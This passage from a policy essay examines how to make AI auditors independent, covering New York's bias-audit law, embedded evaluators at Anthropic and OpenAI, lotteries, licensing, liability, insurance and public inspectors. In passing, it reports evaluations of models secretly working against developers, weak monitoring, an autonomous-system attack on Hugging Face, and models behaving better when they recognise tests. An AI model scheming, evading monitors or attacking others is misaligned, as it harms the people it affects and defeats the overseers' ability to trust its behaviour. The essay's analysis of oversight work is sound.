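The law also gave auditors paying work. The same collection includes reports from 11 audit firms, and Holistic AI, DCI and BABL AI together wrote more than half of them. Some auditors did more than the law required. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which auditors working under the law helped to develop, adds checks of governance and risk to the ratio the law requires. One interviewee said the audits had got clients to document their AI systems and talk about using them responsibly. The market remained small, though. In August 2025, Miller reported in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big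 tech isn't happy* that only a handful of companies offered independent audits to makers of automated decision tools.

These firms now use their experience to influence other laws. BABL AI testified for California's AB 1405. Eticas built software that automates compliance with Local Law 144. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the software and the law's shortcomings in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, which they offer as help to other governments writing similar rules. They are among the people who know those shortcomings best and would profit most if another city passed an audit law.

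No one knows whether hiring in New York became fairer, because too few employers have published audits, and those that published in both 2023 and 2024 often changed which data they used. There is also no record of whether employers cut back on other checks for bias once they had to pay for these audits, as the multitask model predicts they might.

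## Ways to make assessors independent of the companies they assess

Like New York's bias auditors, people who evaluate frontier models need information that companies may not want to share. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, on terms that no law required. Those terms show how much independence developers will accept voluntarily and what a law might need to add.

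### The terms inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

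Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own terms in detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the others.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Scope and access | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much AI speeds up its research | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto a report |
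| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with limits on whom they can talk to | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
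| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |

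At least two of these evaluators work without a fee. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from developers (free use of their models) for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Transluce is taking no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

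Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. A possible takeover gives a company a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer, but a company desperate to please OpenAI would probably have accepted.

OpenAI had a large say in what the evaluators would look for. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but the same delay could keep a bad finding out of the news until after a model's release.

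Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything substantive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

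Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. A whistleblower's account might therefore stay private. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency". Transluce will likewise publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

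Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will see more than the Illinois attorney general is entitled to see under the state's audit law. But it is part of OpenAI's own governance, so the full report doesn't have to go to any public official.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic several times. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model internally. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but accepted it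 because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had said that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

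Jurkovic and colleagues wrote this review before METR had employee-like access, using only the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments and did not change the review's conclusions.

By November METR could see much more but had to leave much of it out of its report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

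A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. It added that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

METR's reviews are good evidence that an outside assessor can embarrass a developer and keep its access, at least at Anthropic and for now. But METR has no fee to lose, so its reviews don't show that a paid auditor would do the same. Readers also see only published reviews, so they can't tell how often evaluators have softened a draft for fear of a veto.

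Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, so Accenture earns money when Anthropic's products do well. Accenture is large enough that it hardly depends on any one developer, so a simple test of dependence would miss this kind of conflict.

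### Random assignment and common funds

Under random assignment, a public body would keep a list of qualified assessors, choose one at random for each developer and pay it from fees collected from all the developers. Suppose an audit earns a firm $400,000 in profit, and a lenient report gives the firm a 90% chance of being rehired while a harsh one gives it 50%. Being lenient then adds $160,000 to the firm's expected profit from next year's contract. If the contract is instead assigned by lottery among four firms, each has a 25% chance whatever it reported, so a lenient report doesn't raise its expected profit.

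The arrangement worked in Gujarat when researchers combined it with repeat measurements and higher fees. It would be harder to use for frontier AI, because few organisations can assess it and they have different skills. A lottery might send specialists in biological weapons to examine a developer's cybersecurity. The public body could draw a separate name for each specialism, but some specialisms might have only one or two candidates, so developers could guess whom they would get.

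Firms that struggle to attract clients, because they are small or aren't very good, would benefit most. Since every firm on the list would be sure of a share of the work, a place on it would be worth a lot, and sellers would have a reason to lobby over the qualifications.

A simpler version is a common fund that pays evaluators but lets them choose which developers to examine. If contributions were voluntary and six developers each gave a sixth of the money, any of them could cut the fund's budget by 17% after a bad report. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. METR and Transluce would be obvious candidates for the money, since both do work without charging a fee and now have to find other funding for it.

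Governments could also pay assessors from general taxation, and they already do on a small scale. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office with technical methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Publicly funded evaluators can therefore still influence the rules, and METR may end up doing assessments with methods it helped a regulator choose. Its help may well improve those methods, but officials should still ask other experts to check them.

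### Federal licences

Under the Great American AI Act draft, licensed IVOs would have audited how the largest developers managed risk and would have reported to federal overseers. This duty to report would have given the government its own source of information, so it would not have had to rely on what the developers chose to publish.

The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would still typically choose and pay the IVOs. The threat of losing a licence might deter leniency, but as with Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, officials would find it hard to spot bad work, and to revoke a licence when few firms hold one. The first firms to get licences would benefit most, because they could help define normal practice before competitors arrived.

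Congress has not passed the draft's bipartisan successor, the FRONTIER Act. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and after that supporters would have to introduce the bill again.

Developers have also been drafting legislation. A bill proposed by Anthropic leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Anthropic could therefore have more influence than any auditor over the final federal rules on who may audit it, much as Stigler's theory would predict for a small profession with a few powerful customers.

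Connecticut may provide the first evidence on how licensing works. Its consumer-protection department will approve the IVOs in the state's pilot. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't fully protect it from liability. If a certified product harms someone, a lawsuit could reveal what the IVO checked.

### Limits on consulting and liability for bad audits

A ban on consulting for audit clients would stop auditors from going easy on a client in the hope of selling it more profitable services. California's AB 1405 includes a partial ban, which forbids auditors to check controls they helped design. A full ban would cover all advice to the client, including advice unrelated to the audit.

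A ban on selling other services to the companies they assess would cost the large accounting firms significant revenue. EY planned in 2022 to split off its consulting business, partly because independence rules kept its consultants from selling to its audit clients, but dropped the plan the following year. Specialists that only audit would gain from a ban, since they have no other services to give up.

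The ban wouldn't affect the audit fee, which can be reason enough to keep a client happy. It also wouldn't cover Accenture's interest in Anthropic, because that income comes from the businesses adopting Claude. A better rule would cover any substantial income that depends on the developer's success, whoever pays it. Apollo sells a monitoring product called Watcher, so a strict version of this rule might force Apollo to choose between selling software and evaluating the companies that could buy it. It might be right to demand that choice in a mature market, but there are only a handful of capable evaluators at present, and the public could lose one of them.

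Legislators could also let people sue an auditor whose carelessness contributed to their injury. The threat would most affect firms with a lot to lose. But the people harmed by an AI system usually have no contract with its auditor, and courts have long been reluctant to let people sue without one. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled that a lender who had relied on a careless audit couldn't sue the accountants for negligence. American states have since taken different positions, so a legislature that wanted auditors to be liable to the public would need to write that into the law.

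A victim would also have to show that the auditor fell below the normal standard of care, and frontier auditing doesn't yet have one. Auditors might respond by agreeing on a checklist they could defend in court, which would push audits toward the procedures critics already complain about.

Damages could also far exceed audit fees. A limited audit of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe costs up to $600,000, so a single $1 billion judgment would equal the fees from more than 1,600 of them. A small laboratory facing that risk would probably go bankrupt, leave the market or never enter it, while the largest accounting firms could buy insurance and stay. Congress could cap damages at, say, ten times the audit fee. A $600,000 audit would then expose the auditor to $6 million in damages, enough to frighten most firms without making the work uninsurable.

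### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI proposes replacing auditors chosen by developers with compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to find an insurer willing to cover the harm the developer might cause. The insurer would examine the developer, or hire someone to do it, and then set a premium and conditions. A developer with poor safety practices would pay more or get no cover. It could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose money if it misjudged the risk.

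Insurance has improved safety before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because explosions cost it money. Boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn which precautions worked. Some AI failures are also common enough to learn from, such as customer-service agents promising refunds they shouldn't or coding agents deleting files. An insurer could collect thousands of claims for these failures and adjust its prices.

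Catastrophes are different, partly because every policy has a limit. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy covers $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $50 million a year. It would save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't offer a discount large enough to pay for the precaution.

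The developer might still pay for the precaution if it had the other $99 billion and expected to lose it in court. The gap is therefore most serious when the damage exceeds the developer's assets, or when nobody can prove whose model caused the damage. In the second case the insurer pays nothing either, because liability insurance covers only what the policyholder legally owes.

The insurer would also have trouble estimating the 1-in-1,000 figure. If each developer's true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of six developers running for ten years without a catastrophe would be about 94%. If the risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be about 55%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help an insurer choose between two premiums that should differ by a factor of ten.

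An insurer would have to rely on expert opinion and tests, as auditors do now. Its managers might also earn bonuses for years by selling cheap policies before a claim arrived. And if several developers shared the same flaw, claims could arrive at the same time, so insurers would have good reason to exclude catastrophes from their policies unless the law forbade it.

The insurance system for American nuclear power is a partial solution. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than it covers, they all contribute to a shared fund. This gives each operator a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. The law also limits the total they have to pay, so the public bears any costs above that limit. A similar fund for frontier AI would give Anthropic a direct interest in OpenAI's safety practices, though it might also give the two companies an excuse to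 exchange information that competition law would normally stop them from sharing.

Insurers, brokers and firms such as AIUC that combine insurance with certification would profit most from an insurance mandate. Compulsory insurance is still promising for common, moderate harms, where insurers can learn from their losses. But for the disasters that frontier AI laws mainly address, the people deciding whether a developer is safe enough would have less of their own money at risk than the proposal suggests.

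### Public inspectors

A government could also employ the assessors itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. As with a client-paid audit, the money comes from the industry, since plant owners' fees cover most of the agency's budget, but the owners can't choose or replace the inspectors.

Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks, but METR has less power. Bank examiners have the legal right to demand documents, and their agency can order a bank to change what it does. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain publicly but couldn't make the company let it back in.

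Public inspectors also fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, a Federal Reserve review found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough on the ones they had found. Another American agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and some lenders could choose between it and other regulators. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it in 2007, shortly before getting into serious trouble. Congress abolished the agency three years later. So a public agency can behave rather like a client-paid auditor if the companies it supervises can switch to another regulator.

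For AI, the biggest problem would be that governments struggle to hire and keep experts. Inspectors might also soften their reports in the hope of getting a better-paid job with a developer. Waiting periods before taking such jobs help, but long ones discourage good people from joining the government.

Private assurance firms have the least to gain from public inspection and are likely to point out its weaknesses, though they could still win contracts to supply tools or specialists. The most realistic option may be a mixed system in which public officials choose the assessor, see the full report and repeat some of the tests, while private evaluators do much of the technical work. The officials would need fewer experts than if they did everything themselves, but enough to tell when an evaluator was wrong.

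### What an independent assessor still needs

None of these remedies would guarantee a useful assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists eight factors that it considers necessary for third-party assessment to work, and warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. It cites New York's narrow law as an example. Under that law, even a perfectly independent auditor would have had to calculate the same ratios for the same few tools.

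Access is the most urgent problem for frontier evaluators. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit if this argument were accepted, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument is still strong. A test just before release can't undo harm that a model has already done inside or outside the company, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

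Limits on what a report can cover can undo the benefit of access. Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about that model. Apollo says that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal use, often long before release. Transluce's report could therefore be honest and well argued but still leave out the model that mattered most. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should at least help readers notice what is missing.

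Better assessment methods will take the longest to develop. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. The Center for Democracy and Technology says that assessors can't easily predict how people will use an AI system, and that experts don't agree on the main risks or how they might arise. METR's November assessment is the clearest example of these difficulties. METR had unusually deep access, took no money from Anthropic and could publish its own conclusions, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.
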